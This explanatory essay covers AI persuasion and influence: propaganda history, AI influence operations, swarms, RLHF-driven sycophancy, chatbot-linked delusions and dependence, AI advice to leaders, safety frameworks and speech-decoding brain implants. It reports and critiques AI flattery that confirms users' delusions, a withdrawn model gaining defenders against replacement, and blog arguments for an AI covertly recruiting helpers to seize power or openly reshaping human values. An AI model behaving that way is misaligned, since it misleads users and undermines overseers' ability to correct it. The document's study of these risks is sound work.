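In Rwanda in 1994, government forces, militias and ordinary citizens killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used the country's hills to estimate the station's effect. Hills block radio signals, so similar villages could have very different reception for reasons unrelated to local politics. Yanagizawa-Drott compared reception with the number of people prosecuted for taking part and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, and this spillover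 was larger than the broadcasts' direct effect on militia violence.

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier argued, in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), that radio was not a main cause. Many people couldn't receive RTLM, and its most explicit broadcasts often came after killing had begun. The perpetrators he interviewed mostly described other men recruiting or pressuring them in person. Gordon Danning (2018) criticised Yanagizawa-Drott's study, arguing that being in range of a station is a poor measure of whether people listened to it.

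These accounts are broadly compatible. If the station caused a tenth of the violence, the other nine tenths would have happened without it, which fits what Straus heard from perpetrators. But a tenth of the violence still meant tens of thousands of deaths. The station had this effect in a country with a civil war, organised militias and a government that wanted the killing.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that while the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with radio reception. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor and gaining control of the broadcasts. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Nazi broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had long been strong, and backfired where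 it had been weak.

In both countries, propaganda did the most damage when a government or its allies controlled the channel and many listeners already shared the hatred. An AI campaign run by outsiders has neither advantage. A private chat also doesn't let people know that their neighbours are hearing the same call, as a radio broadcast does. Someone who would join a mob only if others did learns nothing from a chatbot about whether others will join, unless it can fake evidence that they will.

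### AI influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Governments and companies already use AI for covert influence. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (August 2025) described leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. AI developers have since published detailed accounts of campaigns they found on their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports on two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October.

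Investigators rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to six, for campaigns with the widest impact.

| Operation | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts probably from China, on the cost of electricity for American data centres | Posts on one platform | 1 |
| A French advertising agency working for paying clients | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
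| A Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news outlet | 2 |
| Russian accounts promoting a supposed expert institute | Posts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |
| Iran-linked fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| A Russian-run think tank in Latin America | Research, news stories and fake audio clips | 5 |

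Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. Americans were already angry about their electricity bills before the data-centre campaign, and Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations into influence operations at OpenAI, described it as "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate", according to Tom's Hardware.

The more successful operations relied on audiences that others had already built. The Central African one used a local FM station, and Anthropic found that material reached the most people when state radio or television carried it. The Latin American think tank employed local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, which the government had to deny. But Johnson notes that the Iranian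 articles often attracted few comments even though real outlets had published them.

The scale measures how far content travels, so a campaign can rate highly without changing anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The published cases are also a skewed sample. Developers often catch campaigns during preparation, which makes them look weaker, and can't see campaigns that run on downloaded models.

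### Swarms

Persuasion campaigns may become more capable by using AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts are easier to catch because they post similar things at similar times.

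The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand apparently unconnected accounts could make a fringe view look normal. A private chatbot lacks this appearance of wide support. A swarm could also harass a journalist until they gave up public life, or cast doubt on courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seemed reasonable.

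False consensus also damages group judgement. If a hundred people guess independently, their average is typically off by a tenth as much as one person's guess. If their errors are correlated at 0.25 because they have all read the same planted claims, the average is typically off by about half as much as one person's guess, and adding more people barely helps.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and nobody has publicly measured a swarm's effect on a real population. The closest evidence is from an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran without permission on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Their AI accounts posed as humans and posted more than 1,000 comments over several months. A draft paper, which the researchers abandoned after an outcry in 2025, reported that these comments changed users' views at three to six times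 the human rate. Users of that forum want to hear opposing arguments, so the same comments would probably change fewer minds elsewhere.

### Why more misinformation may change little

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. There was already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, so extra supply mostly goes unread. A small minority of people account for most of the reading, and they seek out misinformation because it suits views they already hold. Better-quality fakes also add little, because producers could already make false stories look credible. Tailoring messages to individuals brings small gains.

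Evidence from before generative AI supports them. One estimate put fake news at 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust and that its human staff limited how quickly it could adapt.

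Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. If two parties reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, the formula gives a net effect of about zero. This protection is weak where one side controls the channels, as the Nazis did from 1933. The average effect can also be zero when each side's chatbots mainly make its own supporters more committed, which is the hardening that worries Kokotajlo.

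The argument about demand works best for articles and posts, which people can ignore. It works less well for a chatbot that people already consult for help with homework or a tax form, because it has their attention. It also doesn't cover operations like the Latin American think tank, which reach people through sources they didn't choose for their politics. But the sceptics are probably right about an outside group trying to convert a population with unsolicited text.

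### When people no longer know whom to believe

The second route is a loss of trust in reliable news, which doesn't depend on demand for misinformation. In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), Acerbi, Altay and Mercier modelled how accurate people's beliefs are if most of the news they see is reliable. A one-point increase in acceptance of reliable news improved accuracy more than eliminating belief in misinformation. The model is usually used to argue for worrying less about fakes, but it also implies that if fear of fakes makes people slightly less willing to believe reliable news, that fear could do more damage than the fakes themselves.

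Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing true stories as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic with over 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend*. They found that it won politicians some support when people had only read about a scandal, but generally failed when there was a video. That difference may shrink now that AI can produce convincing video.

Flooding can also ruin a forum without persuading anybody. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including over 7 million from a single college student. Officials couldn't learn from the comments what the public thought. Language models can now make every fake comment different.

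An official response to a persuasion campaign can do more harm than the campaign. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who had won it. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed, but the court's decision voided every vote and forced a new election.

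Some evidence suggests that distrust leads to deaths. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared Covid infections across 177 countries and territories. It estimated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if all countries had matched the top quarter for trust in government, and about 40% fewer if all countries had matched the top quarter for trust between people. The comparison can't prove that trust caused the difference in infections, because high-trust countries differ in many other ways.

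There is little sign so far that AI has caused a general collapse of trust. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of news audiences found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time in each year from 2023 to 2025, while AI-generated content spread rapidly. Schroeder and colleagues mention that people may also respond to unreliable feeds by relying more on professional journalism or on people they know. They add that platforms have a reason to limit unreliable content, because they would lose money if users left.

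Even a severe loss of trust would probably lead to catastrophe only if it coincided with something like an engineered pandemic or a threat of nuclear war, and stopped people from responding in time. That makes it a risk factor. Societies could recover from it as long as they still had courts, newspapers and scientific institutions to rebuild around.

### Labels, proof of personhood and AI fact-checkers

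Provenance labels, which tell people where a text or picture came from, have done little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people believe them less, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Signed records of a picture's history work somewhat better. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2023), the records helped people spot deceptive images, but incomplete records also made people doubt honest ones. Most content will have incomplete records until nearly every camera and platform supports signed records.

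Proof of personhood would let users show that a real person is behind an account, perhaps without revealing who. This could make it much harder to create a thousand fake citizens, but it can't show who wrote an account's posts, and people could sell their accounts or lose control of them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people have no identity documents and that dissidents need anonymity. They suggest accounts that are verified but anonymous, along with small fees. At a dollar a month each, a million fake accounts would cost $12 million a year, which a government could afford but a spammer could not.

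From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. The share of comments that were abusive fell by only about one percentage point, and in 2011 hackers stole the personal data of some 35 million users of one company's sites. The constitutional court struck the law down in 2012. Anonymous credentials would avoid storing so much personal data, but there is no comparable large-scale evidence that they reduce manipulation.

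AI fact-checkers could in principle answer AI-written claims as fast as they appear. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested one in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). The model correctly identified most false headlines, yet people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it gave an uncertain verdict on a false one, they believed it more. The test used an early ChatGPT model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which is a more hopeful precedent, perhaps because the AI responds to each person's own reasons.

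Defenders could also look for coordination between accounts without judging whether their posts are true. Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring with public audits, plus an international network of observatories to share evidence. They expect attackers to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They also want to cut off firms that sell influence campaigns. This would have affected the French and Turkish operations, but not a state broadcaster.

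## AI influence on chatbot users and on people in power

A chatbot already has the attention of people who ask it for help with a letter or advice about a marriage, while a campaign would have to win that attention. If the chatbot also has some influence over what its users believe and decide, it could matter by slightly affecting hundreds of millions of ordinary users or by strongly affecting a few very powerful ones.

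### How a long relationship differs from one message

In the persuasion experiments, a stranger argued one point for about 15 minutes at most. Someone who uses an assistant for 15 minutes a day spends about 90 hours a year with it. The assistant may have stored facts about their job, health and quarrels, which it can use to tailor its answers. If it has been right about tax forms and recipes, they have some reason to trust it on questions they can't check. They also tend to ask for advice just before sending a message or signing a contract, so its effect has little time to fade.

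Long conversations are also harder to make safe. A remark that is harmless on its own may be worrying after fifty similar ones, and OpenAI calls recognising such risks a difficult, long-term challenge.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Developers can cause it by accident when they train a model on people's preferences. After the model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

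In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increases flattery. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

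Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons, the odds that they prefer it are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by 1.5^β. If raters prefer it in only 40% of comparisons, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by (2/3)^β.

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time | If they choose it 40% of the time |
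|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

A mild preference among the raters becomes a strong habit in the model, though none of them asked for a flatterer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour sycophantic replies, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, public reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on approval therefore makes a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions, though not on all of them.

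One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a mistake. In the example with the 60% preference, a penalty of about 0.41 would cancel the effect. But the developer needs software that reliably recognises agreement, which is difficult to build because users often imply what they believe without stating it.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released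 the update and began withdrawing it a few days later.

Milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so a developer that fixes the problem may lose customers.

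In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, the advice had the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. Labelling a chatbot as an AI would therefore do little to protect its users.

### Delusions, dependence and loneliness

The most serious reports concern people whose delusions begin or worsen while they are talking to a chatbot, which journalists call "AI psychosis". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the shares come to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

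These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would use it even if it had no effect on them. The rates are also hard to measure. If only 0.02% of users had signs of psychosis and the detection software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the rest, the measured rate would be 0.07%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses in these areas by 65–80%, judged by its own standards. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

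In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

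A newer trial avoids both problems. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Someone picked at random from that group would be less lonely than someone from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had taken questions to friends or colleagues that they would normally have asked an AI. Their general well-being didn't measurably change.

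Over 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so AI can apparently displace some human contact even when people don't use it as a companion. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the block ended, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Participants knew whether they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers.

The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. However, only 439 of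 the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose for themselves whether to use the service.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models rate whether each conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

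Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the user sought confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Some users became convinced that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude told them that ordinary coincidences were proof. Others asked Claude to judge their partner or had it write all their romantic messages. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development.

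Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users with distorted beliefs mostly kept believing them. These rates are probably too low, because few users come back to report that advice turned out badly. They are also imprecise, because the classifier sometimes made mistakes and each conversation was rated in isolation.

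Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users approved of conversations with at least moderate potential for these problems more often than average, and such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise might mean that Claude's behaviour changed, or that more vulnerable people were using it or sending ratings. A standard reward model did not clearly encourage or discourage such answers, so training on approval may not explain the rise.

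### Why these harms don't yet add up to a catastrophe

AI influence that harms one person in a thousand can be a public health problem without threatening civilisation. To threaten civilisation, it would have to push a great many people in the same direction, or leave those who could correct it unable to do so.

Sycophancy mostly pushes people in different directions. If an employer and a union organiser both ask a sycophantic model about their dispute, it tells each of them that they are right. They may then find it harder to compromise, so sycophancy is a plausible risk factor, but sycophancy doesn't give anyone control over them.

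The exceptions are beliefs on which a model has the same bias with every user, including beliefs about AI. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, attached users protested so loudly that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o didn't need to plan anything to gain these defenders. A developer or regulator trying to withdraw a dangerous model might face the same resistance from many more people.

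Sharma and colleagues suggest a slower route to a loss of control. Before AI replaces people at work, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the AI users win because they are faster, but their work expresses their own values less and less, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want while people still hold all the jobs. This would be an early stage of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. So far there is evidence of the individual lapses, but none that they change what whole professions produce.

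### Could an AI change human values openly?

*Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that an AI with unusual values might do better to promote them openly than to hide them until it is strong enough to win. People who worry about AI takeover usually imagine the second strategy. Human tastes and customs change all the time, and an AI that talks to billions of people could write essays, start fashions or take its values for granted in conversation. In the post's example, an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X designs an attractive flag with that pattern and hopes it catches on.

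The argument compares what an AI could expect to gain from taking over the world with what it could expect to gain from changing human values. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over can expect 0.1% of the future. If it has an even chance of permanently shifting 1% of what people want, it can expect 0.5%, with far less risk of being shut down. AIs might therefore scheme less than people fear, but they could start trying to change human values long before any AI could take over.

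The argument is weakest where it claims the change would be permanent. The effects of single conversations mostly fade within months, and a fashion has to compete with every later one. An AI also can't campaign openly for strange values unless its developer lets it, because the developer can retrain it as soon as anyone complains. A model whose answers assume certain values without stating them is more worrying, because even the developer might not notice. This could happen without the model having any aim, if training happened to give it a slant and millions of people asked it who was right in their quarrels.

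Such a change might not be bad, according to the post. People have always taken up new values, often for good reasons, and a few more striped flags would be harmless. The change would be catastrophic if the new values crowded out nearly everything else people care about and people could no longer reconsider them.

### Persuading a few powerful people

An AI wouldn't need to persuade millions of people if it could persuade a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a blog post about superintelligent AI, makes the argument roughly as follows:

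1. Individuals such as Lenin and Napoleon gained control of countries, so it is possible for a person to do so.
2. An AI could help many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress.
3. Chatbots already have enough influence over some users to make them act against their own interests.
4. The head of an AI company is an even better target, because such people tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they have built.
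5. The company's models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk to close to a billion people, so an AI that won over its chief could spread spyware and recruit more helpers.

The historical examples are unrepresentative, since most people who set out to rule a country fail. The post argues that an AI could back enough people to make up for bad luck. If a hundred people each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But a plan with a hundred helpers is much harder to keep secret. The AI could lower that risk by never telling them about each other or the plan, so that each thought they just had a good adviser.

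The third step generalises too quickly from vulnerable users to chief executives. People who fall into delusions with a chatbot are often isolated or already ill, whereas a chief executive has a board, lawyers and rivals for the job. AI has been more persuasive than coached debaters, but only on policy questions, where people had little to lose by changing their minds. Nobody has shown that an AI can persuade a wary person to give up something that matters to them.

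This ability may arrive late. One comment on the post argues that AI may surpass people at mathematics much earlier than at persuasion, because humans have always had to persuade and resist each other, while hardly any of them needed advanced mathematics. Another says that cult leaders relied on drugs and group pressure as well as words. An AI that persuaded its way to power while the world still ran on human labour would have to keep persuading people until it had enough robots to replace them.

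AI advice to leaders could more plausibly lead to catastrophe by accident than as part of a plan. Politicians already ask chatbots for advice. Ulf Kristersson said in 2025, when he was Sweden's prime minister, that he often used them for a second opinion. A leader who asks a sycophantic model about a possible military strike may become surer of a bad idea, just as sycophantic advice made people surer they were right in private quarrels. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, such advice had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and many people think machines are objective.

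Leaders have traditionally protected themselves against bad advice by consulting competing advisers. If three advisers each have a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw and work independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three ask the same model and repeat its answer, they could all miss it as often as 20% of the time. Leaders also differ in how well they resist flattery. A president with a sceptical staff may get less candid advice by asking a chatbot instead, but a dictator whose officials are afraid to speak might hear more truth from even a mildly sycophantic model.

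### Company thresholds and the law

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, treated persuasion as a potential cause of catastrophe. Its "Critical" level covered models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, according to the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed the persuasion category in April 2025 and tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

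OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. According to its announcement of the change, it now handles the risk through rules on how its models should behave, limits on using them for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures make sense against a dishonest campaign, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back. The old category was meant to set one. OpenAI still uses the framework. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* applied it to the cyber abilities of a forthcoming model.

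Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps this threshold under misuse, so it covers people who use a model to manipulate others, not a model that does so unprompted. The company calls the threshold exploratory. A study that Google DeepMind (2026) published in March compared people who got no AI help with people whose AI had either explicit or less direct instructions to steer them, and measured both their beliefs and their behaviour. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own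 judgement.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in harmful ways. The ban on manipulation covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, but it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is unclear how far it applies to a chatbot that learned to flatter users without its developers intending it.

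The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering the catastrophic versions. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, and its definition includes influence on "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as on large populations. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI signed, which committed it to assessing a risk it had removed from its own framework three months earlier. Google and Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused.

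Assessing AI's influence on decision-makers will be difficult. Developers can measure persuasion on paid volunteers, but they can't run a randomised trial on heads of government, and months of advice from a trusted AI may influence people quite differently from a conversation in a laboratory.

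## What brain-computer interfaces can read and change

Chatbots can influence people only through words and pictures, but a brain-computer interface (BCI) works on the brain directly. In principle, it could reveal what people never say and change how they feel without persuading them of anything. Existing implants can turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak into accurate text, and brain stimulation can relieve tremors and obsessive thoughts. But no device can transcribe the thoughts of someone who won't cooperate, or give anyone a chosen belief.

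A BCI that records brain activity cannot necessarily stimulate the brain, and most speech implants only record. The Council of the European Union's *From vision to reality* (2024) sorts BCIs by how they reach the brain. Surgeons place invasive devices in the brain or on its surface, while partly invasive ones get close to it through a blood vessel. Non-invasive devices stay outside the skull, which avoids surgery but gives a weaker, noisier signal.

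### From firing neurons to text

A neuron that fires produces a voltage pulse of about a thousandth of a second. To decode speech, researchers record these pulses from the strip of the brain's surface that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

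1. Four small silicon squares, each with 64 needle-like electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, pick up the voltage.
2. A computer samples each electrode 30,000 times a second. It counts the pulses that stand out from the background, measures the power of the signal, and summarises both every 10 to 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts these numbers into a probability for each phoneme, meaning each distinct sound of English.
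4. Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence.

The network learns from recordings of the user trying to say sentences shown on a screen. The user can't speak intelligibly, so nobody knows exactly when they attempted each sound, but the training method needs only the sentence. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023), one woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, attempted 10,850 sentences.

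Suppose someone tries to say "let's walk in the park". The lips make both *p* and *b*, so they are easy to confuse, and the network gives "bark" 60% and "park" 40%. If the language model rates "park" as 50 times more likely in that sentence, the combined odds are 20 to 0.6 in favour of "park". The system then shows "park" with about 97% confidence, which would be the wrong word for a user who meant "bark".

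Brain-computer interfaces that decode speech rely heavily on language models to correct errors. Willett and colleagues' network got about a fifth of phonemes wrong. If those errors were independent, a word of four phonemes would be right only 41% of the time. With a language model, the system got 76% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 91% with a vocabulary of 50.

AI has improved every stage of a brain-computer interface after the electrodes. When Willett and colleagues ran the same recordings through a better language model, the share of wrong words fell from 23.8% to 17.4%. Brain signals drift, so on test days Willett's team spent an average of 140 minutes collecting new examples and retraining the network. Card and colleagues use a transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, which keeps adjusting in the background, and their user needs at most 20 practice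 sentences a day. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, trained a model on 50,000 hours of brain signals. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that calibration is now several times faster and that users can move a cursor faster than healthy people.

Accuracy still depends partly on hardware. In Willett and colleagues' data, doubling the number of electrodes cut the error rate to 57% of its previous level. If that trend continued, quadrupling the number would remove about two thirds of the errors.

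### How well speech implants work

Before 2023, an implant on the surface of the brain had reached 15.2 words a minute with 25.6% of words wrong, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces*. In 2023, Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute. Another team reached 78 that year, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

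The biggest gain in accuracy came in 2024 with the device described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. It decoded 97.5% of its user's words correctly over more than eight months, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes results for imagined speech from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025).

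| Year | What users did | People | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 1 | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Tried to speak, with surface electrodes | 1 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| 2024 | Tried to speak | 1 | 125,000 | about 30 | 2.5% |
| 2025 | Imagined speaking | 3 | 50 | – | 14–33% |
| 2025 | Imagined speaking | 2 | 125,000 | – | 26–54% |
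| 2026 | Tried to speak aloud | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| 2026 | Mouthed words silently | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

All these results come from only four people. The man in the 2024 and 2026 rows also took part in the imagined-speech experiments, as did Willett and colleagues' participant.

That man, who has ALS, has used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and holds a full-time job. He communicates at 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven using an interpreter or a head-controlled mouse. In daily life, he rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right and another 26% as mostly right, and he corrected 13% himself. His sentences average about eleven words, so if errors were independent, roughly 94% of words would be right. This is well below the 99% he reaches when copying sentences from a screen. Card and colleagues found that fatigue, speed and topic all affected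 his accuracy. The implant connects to a cart of computers by wires that pass through his skin, and his carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting it up.

### Can an implant read private thoughts?

People can keep their words from these systems by not trying to speak. Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is closer to what the dictatorship story requires. Kunz and colleagues studied it in four people with paralysis and found that imagining a word produces a weaker version of the brain activity produced by trying to say it, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some inner speech.

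They then tested whether they could decode words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine. One woman memorised sequences of three arrows, such as up, right, up. Using recordings from her speech area, they could decode the directions at better than chance. They couldn't when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a line drawing, which suggests she had been silently repeating the longer sequences. Two other people counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted.

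Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoded text was "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". Kunz and colleagues didn't publish this text because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

Kunz and colleagues also tried two ways to stop a speech implant from revealing inner speech by accident. In one, the system decodes nothing until the user silently thinks a password, which was "chitty chitty bang bang", according to the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. The system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether one participant had thought the password. The other method trains the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. The decoder can tell inner speech from attempted speech because attempts to speak also shift the overall level of brain activity, but this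 method was tested only on recordings. Both methods protect well against accidents, but neither would stop a government that controlled the software, because it could remove the password or retrain the decoder.

Accuracy also varies a lot between people. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* tested eight imagined words in a different brain area. The decoder was right 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *Don't put words in my mouth* adds that hearing speech can falsely activate an implant, so a transcript might attribute somebody else's words to the user.

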